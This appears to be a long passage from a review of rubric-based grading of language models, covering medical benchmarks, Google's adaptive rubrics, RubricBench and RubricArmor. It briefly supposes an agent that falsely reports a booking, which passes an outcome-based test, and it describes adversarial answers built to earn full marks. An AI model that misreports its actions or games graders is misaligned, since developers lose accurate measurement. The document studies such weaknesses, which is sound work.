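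As Borgohain and Mariathas argue, this disagreement caps the score any grader can reach, but the cap is well above GPT-4.1's 0.71. With two physicians per pairing, a grader that matched every unanimous pair would still contradict one physician in each split pair, and its macro-F1 could be as high as about 0.86. Physician disagreement therefore probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4.1's errors.

A separate group of physicians had labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The physicians judging the pairings disagreed most where the user had left out information or written ambiguously, splitting on 28.0% of pairings. They split on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. More complete test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but HealthBench leaves information out of some conversations on purpose,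 to test whether a model asks for it. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Since no physician judged the same pairing twice, nobody knows how much of the remaining variation is due to chance.

### Google's AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 of the benchmark's questions to Google and obtained 3,474 usable Overviews. GPT-4.1 graded these against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion.

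The researchers had no clinicians to check the verdicts, so they repeated OpenAI's validation on a random sample of 3,000 pairings. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.709 in the original validation, while the physicians scored 0.681 when judged against one another. This is good evidence that the original result can be repeated with the same model, prompt and data. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts on the Overviews are accurate, because 85% of the criteria in the study were specific to one conversation and the validation data contain only consensus criteria.

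On average, the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. The Overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer answers.

A score of 38% is hard to interpret without knowing what a good doctor would score. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 cases from ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, and had other physicians grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. Such rubrics list what an ideal answer could contain, which is much more than most doctors would write.

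The errors in the Overviews are more worrying than the average score. One consensus criterion requires an answer to be free of factual errors, and 93.4% of the 861 Overviews graded on it passed. But 2,065 Overviews had rubrics that listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews made at least one such claim. The share was 28% among Overviews that had passed the general check. GPT-4.1 apparently finds an error more easily when the criterion describes it. The exact rates are uncertain, since a single wrong "met" verdict is enough to flag an Overview.

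The mix of criteria also affects the score. On accuracy and completeness, the Overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the specific ones. Questions with two or three criteria, many of them consensus criteria, averaged 76.7%, and those with eight or more averaged 35.7%. Part of that gap reflects how the physicians wrote the rubrics and is weak evidence of how hard the questions were.

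### Three senior physicians as a yardstick

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language set of 1,536 items. The hardest 365 each contain a real laboratory report and leave the clinical problem unstated. Physicians wrote the criteria and linked every medical claim in them to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. Unlike in HealthBench, any safety-critical error sets the score for the whole item to zero. If the rubric listed aspirin as such an error, the answer about the feverish baby would get 0% instead of 15%.

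Zhao and colleagues tested their grader, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, against three senior physicians. The physicians judged one model's answers to 159 of the laboratory items, which gave 1,296 criterion-level verdicts. They had not worked on the rubrics and could not see the grader's verdicts or one another's. The researchers scored the grader against the physicians' majority vote. For comparison, they scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed.

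They would accept the grader if either of two conditions held:

- its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores; or
- its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average.

The rule is lenient. A grader could pass while doing worse than two of the three physicians, and a small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. The leniency didn't affect this result, since the grader's macro-F1 was 0.930 (interval 0.915 to 0.945) and the physicians averaged 0.904.

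Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, at 0.848 for the grader and 0.801 for the physicians. Zhao and colleagues caution against concluding that the grader is better than physicians at such judgements, since the physicians often disagreed about them. The test covered only one model's answers and left out the 852 shorter scenarios, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

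Hisada and colleagues tested graders on criteria written for single conversations, which OpenAI's validation left out. Two physicians judged each of 997 criteria, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The best of nine graders, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.851 against the settled verdicts. All nine graders scored higher than the two physicians did against each other (0.756), but this comparison favors the graders because settled verdicts are less noisy than one physician's. Against the settled verdicts, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, although their own votes had helped determine those verdicts.

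| Test | Standard | Grader's macro-F1 | Physicians' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench consensus criteria, repeated by Agnoli and colleagues | Individual physicians' verdicts | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench conversations adapted by Hisada and colleagues | Verdicts after disagreements were settled | 0.851 | 0.858 and 0.898 |
| Laboratory items of Zhao and colleagues | Majority of three physicians | 0.930 | 0.904 |

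The grader's score ranges from 0.71 to 0.93, but in every row it is close to physicians' score against a similar standard. A medical grader's macro-F1 therefore means little without the physicians' score on the same data. A grader that matches physicians can still make the same mistakes they do.

### What physicians' criteria buy, and what they cost

Physicians can write criteria that check the particular facts that matter in a case, and such criteria account for much of a rubric's ability to tell correct answers from false ones. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, scored 490 pairs of a correct and a false medical answer with several kinds of rubric. A model had written the most specific rubrics. When the researchers removed from these rubrics every criterion that checked a specific fact, the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39% for the false answers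 that were hardest to detect.

Written criteria also let outsiders check what a score is based on, which they could not do if a grader simply gave an answer 7 out of 10. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare medical guidelines with 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of clinicians' chats. It found that the relevant guideline supported 881 of the criteria, contradicted 28 and did not address 67. Most of the others were not about medicine.

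Hisada and colleagues found mistakes in the original HealthBench criteria. In a conversation about postpartum depression, an answer could earn 7 points for suggesting that the mother split or skip doses of her antidepressant and lose 10 for the same advice. Under another rubric, an answer lost 8 points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. A third rubric contained the unfinished criterion "Uses heavily technical terms like." More than a third of the problems the team corrected came from the original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan. The team could find these mistakes because the criteria are public, but mistakes in a static rubric keep affecting scores until someone corrects them.

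Criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. One rubric about chest pain required the Brazilian emergency numbers. In a plain Japanese translation, none of 54 answers met this criterion. After the team replaced the numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers met it, and the total score of one answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 51% to 84%. Across 18 models, the adaptation raised the average score by less than 3 percentage points and left the ranking largely the same, so an evaluator who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

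This work is slow and expensive. Adapting one existing conversation to Japan took about an hour of physicians' work and cost about 11,000 yen, even though a language model had drafted the changes. At that rate, adapting all of HealthBench would take about 5,000 hours, and writing the rubrics from scratch presumably took longer. Yan and colleagues call relying on so much human annotation prohibitively expensive, and instead have a model derive criteria from physicians' online replies.

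### Merits and errors nobody foresaw

A sentence that no criterion covers has no effect on the score. If the answer about the feverish baby also recommended a hundred times the correct dose of paracetamol, it would still score 15%. It would get no credit for telling the mother which warning signs to watch for on the way to the hospital.

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics detect errors in medical answers. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model, which did not see the rubric, insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers from HealthBench, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and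 LiveMedBench, the altered answer often got the same score as the original. The rubrics detected errors best when they explicitly checked the fact in question, and worst when the errors were additional ones that the rubric writers had no reason to anticipate.

Good answers can lose points in a similar way. On the laboratory items of Med Evidence Bench, many criteria require the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models earned an average of 16.5% of the points on these items. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points for naming a source, and that one relying on an equivalent international guideline might get no credit.

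Long answers have an advantage because they have more chances to mention something on the list of criteria. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points per 1,000 characters. Some of the extra text was no doubt useful. Correcting for length left the ranking of the ten models unchanged on the laboratory items and changed it only slightly on the shorter scenarios.

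Farrow and colleagues also tried two ways of catching more errors. Adding criteria for known types of error caught more of them, but someone has to think of each type in advance. Checking the answer's claims against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, which had no inserted errors.

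## Google's pass-fail tests written for each prompt

Physicians needed months to write HealthBench's criteria, but a language model can write criteria for a new prompt in a single call, and Google sells this as a service. In July 2026 Google made its evaluation tools for models and agents generally available. Their main feature is the adaptive rubric, developed with Google DeepMind.

A model reads the prompt and writes specific tests that a good answer should pass. A grader then marks the answer pass or fail on each test and gives a reason. The score is the share of tests the answer passes. Google calls each test a "rubric" and the whole list a "rubric group".

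### An optimistic summary in four sentences

Google Cloud's example prompt asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy. The answer reports that solar and wind power are growing, that clean energy is getting cheaper and that the future looks bright. Its fourth sentence mentions problems with the electricity grid. The service writes three tests and grades the answer on each as follows.

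| Test | Verdict | Grader's reason | Could a program decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer summarises the article | Pass | It covers the main points accurately | No |
| It has exactly four sentences | Pass | It has four sentences | Yes |
| It keeps an optimistic tone | Fail | The last sentence raises a negative point | No |

The answer passes two of three tests, so it scores 66.7%.

A program could count the sentences if it doesn't treat the full stop in "Dr. Smith" as the end of one. The service lets developers add their own Python functions for such checks. This is safer than relying on a grader, since even strong graders misjudged some of IFEval's checkable instructions.

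The verdict on tone is debatable. If the article discusses the grid at length, a faithful summary should mention it, and three cheerful sentences arguably outweigh one caveat. An answer that left out the grid would score 100% but tell the reader less about the article, and none of the three tests clearly prevents this. The grader cited accuracy in its reason for the first verdict, but the test only requires the answer to be a summary, so another grader might pass an inaccurate one.

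The pass rate also gives every test the same weight, unlike HealthBench's point system. Four optimistic sentences about football would fail only the first test, so they would also score 66.7%.

### Who writes and who grades

According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the default measure of general quality makes six calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A similar measure, for which the developer must supply the tests, makes only five, so one of the six calls is probably used to write the tests and the other five to grade the answer. Those five probably repeat the same grading of the answer, since another measure also makes five calls to produce a single verdict on whether an answer matches a reference.

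For long conversations with agents, the service makes two calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and five to the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger model apparently writes the tests and the cheaper one applies them. This seems sensible, since a badly chosen test affects every answer to the prompt.

Google suggests using the service to compare its own models with those of other companies. Self-preference could bias the comparison in favor of Google's models when Gemini is the grader. A developer can check for this by applying the same criteria in a custom measure that uses a grader from another company, such as Anthropic.

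### Static scales and computed measures

The service also offers static rubrics, which are the same for every prompt. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* gives one that rates text quality from 1 to 5. A 5 is for text that is exceptionally clear, fluent and concise, follows the instructions fully, and contains nothing its source doesn't support. A 4 is for well-written text that mostly follows the instructions. The summary with the gloomy last sentence would probably get a 4, and so might a cheerful summary with five sentences. The developer can't tell from the number alone which fault to fix. But a 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, unlike a pass rate of 66.7%.

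The static measure for safety gives 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer violates any of five content policies. The one for grounding checks each sentence against a source text. Its score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support, but a single unsupported or contradicted sentence sets it to 0, so every answer gets either 100% or 0. A similar measure for agents reports the share without the zero rule, so an answer with one unsupported sentence in ten scores 90%.

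In the renewable-energy example, the sentence about the grid would pass the grounding measure if the article supports it. Running this measure alongside the adaptive rubric would catch invented claims that the three generated tests might miss.

Developers can use adaptive rubrics on questions that nobody has answered yet, because the rubrics don't need reference answers. BLEU, ROUGE and exact match are also available, but they need a reference answer for every prompt.

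### Tests for agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The user's message often leaves out much of what the agent should do, so the service also uses the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions when it writes tests for an agent. The grader can then check the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer.

Suppose a user tells an AI travel agent, "Book me the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday," and the developer has instructed the agent never to pay before the user confirms the price. A model given only the user's message might write the test "Books the cheapest flight". A model also given the developer's instructions could write "States the price and waits for confirmation before paying". An agent that immediately paid for the cheapest flight would pass the first test and fail the second.

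For longer conversations, the service first identifies the user's goals and then writes tests for them. Google Cloud's *Manage evaluation metrics* distinguishes whether the agent reached the goal from how it got there. The measure of task success is based on visible outcomes and confirmations in the agent's replies, with less weight on individual tool calls, so an agent that falsely reports a booking might pass. A separate measure of tool use checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, and is more likely to catch the false report.

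### The case for adapting

Adaptive tests can check requirements that are essential to one prompt but too specific for a general scale, such as "exactly four sentences." A failed test with a reason also gives the developer something to fix, and for large evaluations the service can group failures with similar causes.

Google's default measure also requires no expert time for each prompt, only its six model calls. Hisada and colleagues needed physicians even to adapt existing criteria. Developers who know what matters in their field can write general guidelines once, such as a ban on financial advice, and the service takes them into account when it writes each list of tests.

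The saving is worthwhile only if the model writes good tests. Experiments can compare its criteria with those of human experts, but there is also a theoretical argument that fixed criteria are bound to fall short.

### A theorem against fixed rubrics

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, present a method in which a model writes criteria for each prompt before it scores the answers. To motivate it, they prove a theorem about fixed criteria. Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores that n criteria give to each pair of a prompt and an answer, and let R be the true quality of the answer. A rubric predicts quality with a weighted sum:

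predicted quality = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ + b

The theorem is that for any finite set of criteria, some R is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. The best prediction from such a sum is then to assign every answer the same value, the average of R, which is no better than ignoring the criteria.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of possible quality functions. The n criteria and the constant b together span at most n + 1 dimensions. If there are more than n + 1 distinct prompt-answer pairs, the space has at least one further dimension. A function along that dimension is at right angles to the criteria and the constant, so its correlation with each criterion is zero.

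For example, suppose half of a medical chatbot's users are doctors, who need technical terms, and half are laypeople, who need plain language. The four cases below are equally common.

| User | Answer uses technical terms | Answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | No | No |
| Layperson | Yes | No |
| Layperson | No | Yes |

Half of the technical answers are good, and so are half of the plain ones, so a fixed criterion that rewards technical terms can't separate good answers from bad ones. Adding points when the user is a doctor doesn't help, because half of the answers to doctors are good too. A model that writes criteria for each prompt could solve the problem by requiring technical terms for doctors and plain language for laypeople.

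But a single fixed criterion, "Uses language suited to the user", would also solve it. Under the theorem, every rubric fails for some notion of quality, but a given notion may still have a rubric that works for it. People who write a rubric usually have some idea of a good answer and choose criteria to match. The proof picks a function to defeat the criteria after they are settled, and nothing in the proof suggests that users' actual preferences look like that function.

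The theorem also applies to CARMO, because CARMO's final score is a number for each pair of a prompt and an answer, like c₁ in the formula. (If the generated criteria vary between runs, the average score over many runs can be used instead.) Some notion of quality must therefore be uncorrelated with CARMO's score too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer generated criteria to fixed ones.

Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of such criteria in real settings. They only informally conjecture that generated criteria avoid the failure, and they assume that the system can find criteria that track the new notion of quality. They also prove that a rubric whose criteria are all relevant predicts quality better than one that contains irrelevant criteria, but this theorem assumes that the generated criteria are the relevant ones,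 which is what is in doubt. In their survey, Chen and colleagues go too far when they credit Gupta and colleagues with showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex notions of quality.

In the chatbot example, the generated criteria help only if the model can identify from the prompt whether a doctor or a layperson is asking and has accurate information about what each needs. If it generates criteria from the false assumption that everyone prefers technical terms, it will write the same useless criterion for every prompt.

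The experiments in *CARMO* support generated criteria more strongly than its theorem does. Gupta and colleagues used RewardBench, a test in which graders pick the better of two answers, to compare their method with a standard prompt that always lists the same general qualities, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Across four grader models and four types of task, generated criteria improved accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by about two percentage points or less. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose much more on difficult chat questions, from 65.6% to 85.7%, while GPT-4's fell from 79.9% to 78.0% on the same questions. All four models are now old, and a stronger grader may need explicit criteria less, or may write better ones.

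### One answer, three pass rates

Adaptive rubrics make scores harder to compare because the same answer can score differently when the tests change. Suppose the service runs again on the renewable-energy prompt and adds two easy tests to the original three, "Is about renewable energy" and "Uses complete sentences". The same answer now passes four of five tests and scores 80%. If another run instead splits the test of tone into "Ends on a hopeful note" and "Mentions no drawbacks", the answer fails both, passes two of four tests and scores 50%.

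If one model's answer scored 80% on the five tests and another's scored 66.7% on the original three, the difference could come entirely from the tests. Google Cloud therefore recommends that developers compare models on the same set of generated tests.

Gupta and colleagues tested something similar with two versions of CARMO, using GPT-4o as the grader. In the first, the grader wrote new criteria each time it scored an answer, so it could judge two answers to the same prompt by different criteria. In the second, it wrote the criteria once from the prompt and applied them to every answer. The second version was more accurate on almost every part of RewardBench. Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation that even these criteria can change when someone repeats the evaluation, because the model generates them with some randomness.

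### Saving and reviewing the tests

Google's service lets a developer generate the tests separately, read them, save them under a name and apply them to several models or agents. Each run then uses the same tests, although the grader may still give a different verdict on the same test. Developers should also specify which version of the measure to use, because the service otherwise switches to the latest one.

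A reviewer can also edit the list of tests before grading begins. For the renewable-energy prompt, they might delete tests that every answer would pass, add "Makes no claim that the article does not support", and reword the tone test to allow a brief mention of drawbacks. They should do this before they see the answers, or they may choose tests that favor the model they prefer. Careful review takes time, and on medical or legal prompts it takes an expert's time, which offsets part of the time saved by generating the tests automatically.

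A saved rubric is still tailored to its prompt but no longer adapts, so its mistakes persist, as they do in HealthBench's rubrics.

Saved tests make two models comparable on one set of prompts, but they do not make pass rates comparable across different sets. Educational testing has a method for this problem, called item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its simplest form,

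chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of tests with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of tests with a difficulty of 2. Without the difficulties, nobody could tell that both figures describe the same model.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) applies item response theory to criteria for grading language models. On decision-support tasks from a financial benchmark, 49 criteria selected this way reached a target correlation that otherwise required 131. Some criteria are evidently much more informative than others, but a plain pass rate weights them all equally. Estimating difficulty requires results from many systems on the same criterion, so this correction works for a stored bank of criteria but not for tests a model has just written for a single prompt.

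The problem is most serious when the service grades live traffic. Adaptive rubrics keep the procedure the same but give each new request its own tests, so the pass rate can fall because the requests have become harder or the tests stricter. This weakens Google's argument that if developers use the same measures before and after launch, a change in live scores points to a problem with the agent and not with the measurement. Developers can check for such changes by regularly running the agent on a fixed set of prompts with saved tests. If that score holds steady while the live score falls, the requests or the tests have probably changed more than the agent has.

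## Model-written criteria tested against human ones

Saving the criteria a model generates makes scores comparable, but it doesn't help if the model wrote the wrong criteria. To find out how often that happens, researchers have a grader judge the same answers with model-written and with human-written criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred.

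### How RubricBench works

Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing collections of human preferences and kept only difficult ones. Some prompts have unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to one's grandparents. In other pairs, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs in which a correct conclusion may hide faulty reasoning.

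Two experts then independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, dropping anything subjective or inessential. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. The experts didn't see either answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one.

Each grader judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the prompt, and with the human rubric. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows how often the grader chose the answer that people preferred.

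| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

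The "27% accuracy gap" that Zhang and colleagues report is a difference in percentage points, and it averages about 26. For DeepSeek, the human rubric cut the share of wrong choices from 42% to 15%.

Without a rubric, two of the graders were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the worse answer in these pairs often looks better. The gap between the rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer usually looks better too.

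A small test with people suggests that the criteria matter more than the grader. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human-written criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Switching to Gemini's criteria lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9 points.

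### What the models missed

One user in RubricBench asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question can't be answered without an interest rate, which the user didn't give. If 120,000 is a single deposit, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. The human-written and model-written criteria led to opposite verdicts.

| | Human-written criteria | Model-written criteria |
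|---|---|---|
| What they check | The answer points out that the interest rate is missing, avoids calculating with a guessed rate and asks for the real one | The calculation is correct for whatever rate the answer assumes |
| Answer that asks for the rate | Accept | Reject, because it gives no figure |
| Answer that assumes 3% | Reject | Accept |

Some users would surely prefer a rough figure with a clearly stated assumption, so the human criteria are open to dispute too. But the model's criteria give no credit for noticing the problem. They had the same gap when a user wanted code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The experts required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic, while the model assumed the conversion was possible and wrote criteria about software libraries and programming style.

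The consequences were worst for requests that a model should refuse. On safety prompts, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% with the human ones. When one user asked for explicit content about a real person, the generated criteria required the requested details, so a refusal failed.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of criteria directly. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method that recovered the most starts from general criteria that people have chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, a share that Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate". Two criteria match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both, so the name is too harsh for useful criteria that the experts left out. When another model rated how necessary each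 criterion was, it put 18% of the model-written criteria and 10% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most generated criteria seem reasonable, but they miss much of what the experts considered essential.

### More computation did not help

Zhang and colleagues had models write up to 32 rubrics per prompt, since a model might catch in a later attempt what it missed in an earlier one. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revising the rubrics didn't help either, as Gemini's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 46.7% to 45.7%.

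Gemini did improve with more human criteria, from 75.4% with two drawn at random from each human rubric to 85.3% with up to eight. Two human criteria thus helped far more than any number of generated ones.

### When a generated rubric is worse than none

On RubricBench, every grader did at least slightly better with its own rubric than with none, but this is not always the case. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o both write the rubrics and grade with them on two sets of answer pairs, JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE contains preferences of chatbot users.

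| GPT-4o's criteria | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Written after reading the samples, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower on both sets with criteria written from the prompt alone, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 10 to 16 points lower. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that distract the grader, but ties may also contribute. In their method, an answer wins only if its total score is higher, so a vague checklist that both answers pass produces no winner. The RubricBench graders compared the answers side by side and always had to choose one, which may be why poor criteria lowered scores less there.

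Sample answers show a rubric writer how answers to the prompt differ. They helped GPT-4o a lot on JudgeBench, but on PPE, using its rubric was still slightly worse than using none until Shen and colleagues refined it. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, their method splits it into narrower ones. It also discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removes duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that overlap.

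A correct answer to compare with can be more useful than generated criteria. Ramirez-Garcia, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of instruction-based LLMs' capabilities to score and judge text-input problems*, had two small models grade 110 university students' answers to computer science questions on a scale from 0 to 4. The models came closest to a human evaluator's marks when they had a reference answer. Even then, their typical error (root mean square) was 1.2 points, more than a quarter of the scale. Criteria generated for each question worked badly on short answers. The evidence is weak because there was only one evaluator, who had used the same reference answers to mark the students.

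Human-written criteria don't always do better than model-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions in head-to-head matches. Rubrics from an automated method developed for the study won 70% of their matches, those a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. Human-written rubrics vary in quality, and each one in RubricBench had two authors and a reviewer.

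### One model's criteria in another model's hands

A sensible criterion is of little use if graders understand it differently. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four tasks: chatting, following instructions, summarising news and summarising biomedical papers. Each criterion had a name, a definition, a scale and scoring instructions. Models then used these criteria to score answers.

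Most of the model-written criteria in GER-Eval corresponded to criteria that people had written for the same task. This is consistent with RubricBench because GER-Eval's criteria cover a whole task and are therefore general, such as "coherence" or "fluency". Models are apparently better at identifying what people value in a summary than what a particular prompt requires.

Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently. When Siro and colleagues added scored examples to the instructions, GPT-4o gave the same scores as before in 85% to 92% of cases on three tasks, and in 59% on news summaries. Agreement between different models was limited, and all the models were less reliable when scoring depended on facts. Changing the grader may therefore change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. These models are now old, and newer ones may agree more, particularly on yes-or-no criteria.

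High consistency is also weak evidence of validity. With human-written criteria, the models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 on chat and instruction following, but at less than 0.3 on biomedical summaries.

### Testing a rubric by editing answers

RubricBench tests whether a rubric picks the better of two answers. Researchers have also counted the criteria that generated and expert rubrics share, or checked whether the two rank a set of answers alike. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that the measured overlap between generated and expert criteria dropped from about 0.5 to 0.1 when they defined a match more strictly. Such figures also don't show whether improving a model's score on the generated rubric would improve its answers by an expert's standard.

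Their method, published in October 2026, tests that directly:

1. A model answers a prompt.
2. Another model writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
3. A grader scores the answer on the generated rubric and on an expert's rubric.
4. The first model edits its answer, changing as little as possible, so that it passes every generated criterion.
5. The grader scores the edited answer on the expert's rubric.

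The result is the share of the missing expert criteria that the edit gained:

transfer = (expert criteria passed after the edit − expert criteria passed before it) / expert criteria failed before it

Suppose the original answer passes six of the ten criteria in the expert's rubric. If the edited answer passes two more but fails one it used to pass, it passes seven, and the transfer is (7 − 6)/4, or 25%. In the reverse test, the model edits the answer to fail every generated criterion, and the researchers count the share of previously passed expert criteria that the edited answer now fails. Both versions can also start from the expert's rubric and measure the effect on the generated one.

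Skalnes and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with physicians' criteria on 105 HealthBench prompts. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the answers. When Terra edited its answers to fail the model-written criteria, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously passed. Editing the answers to pass the model-written criteria made them meet few additional physicians' criteria. Only Opus 5's rubrics led to a statistically significant gain, with the edited answers meeting 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed.

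Answers that improved under the expert's rubric barely improved under the generated ones either. A developer could therefore improve answers by the physicians' standard and see no clear change in the generated score.

One likely reason is that a strong model's first answer already covers the obvious points that any rubric would include, and the points it misses are more specific to each rubric. Edits for single criteria support this. When Terra edited an answer to pass one generated criterion that the answer had failed, 82% to 87% of the edits did not improve the answer on any expert criterion. When Terra edited an answer to fail one generated criterion that the answer had passed, 47% to 57% of the edits did not make the answer worse on any expert criterion.

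The large losses are somewhat less impressive than they look, because an answer that fails every criterion on a sensible list is probably terrible, and almost any rubric would give it a low score. The single edits are a fairer test, and roughly half of their losses carried over. The method also ignores how many points each criterion is worth, so a criterion about calling an ambulance counts as much as one about tone. The pattern held for most of the other models whose answers the researchers tested, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

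### Attacking a rubric to repair it

Some systems look for gaps in a generated rubric before anyone uses it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method in which a model tries to write bad answers that get full marks.

A generated rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" may check only that the answer names Paris, so "Paris, a city in Asia" gets full marks. In RubricArmor, an attacking model writes an answer of this kind and a description of its fault. A grader checks whether the answer passes every criterion, and another model checks whether the fault is real and serious. If both are true, a repairing model revises the rubric, for example by adding a criterion about where Paris is. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.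 The next attack targets the new rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row pass without an accepted revision.

Sometimes a rubric includes the right criterion but words it too vaguely. For example, it may require an answer to define mathematical convergence without saying what the correct definition is, so a grader may accept a wrong one. The repair is to add the correct definition to the criterion. Most repairs seem to sharpen or replace criteria rather than add new ones, because the rubrics hardly grew. On JudgeBench, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

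Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the author and GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write out deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the criteria but had no deliberate fault.

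The gains were 12 or 13 points on JudgeBench's questions about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but less than 5 points on every set about chat, code or safety. A model that can solve a problem can write the solution into the criteria, which probably explains much of the difference. It may also explain why which model wrote the rubrics mattered more than whether they were repaired. With the same grader, unrepaired rubrics by GLM-5.1 reached 85.4% on JudgeBench, while repaired rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 73.6%.

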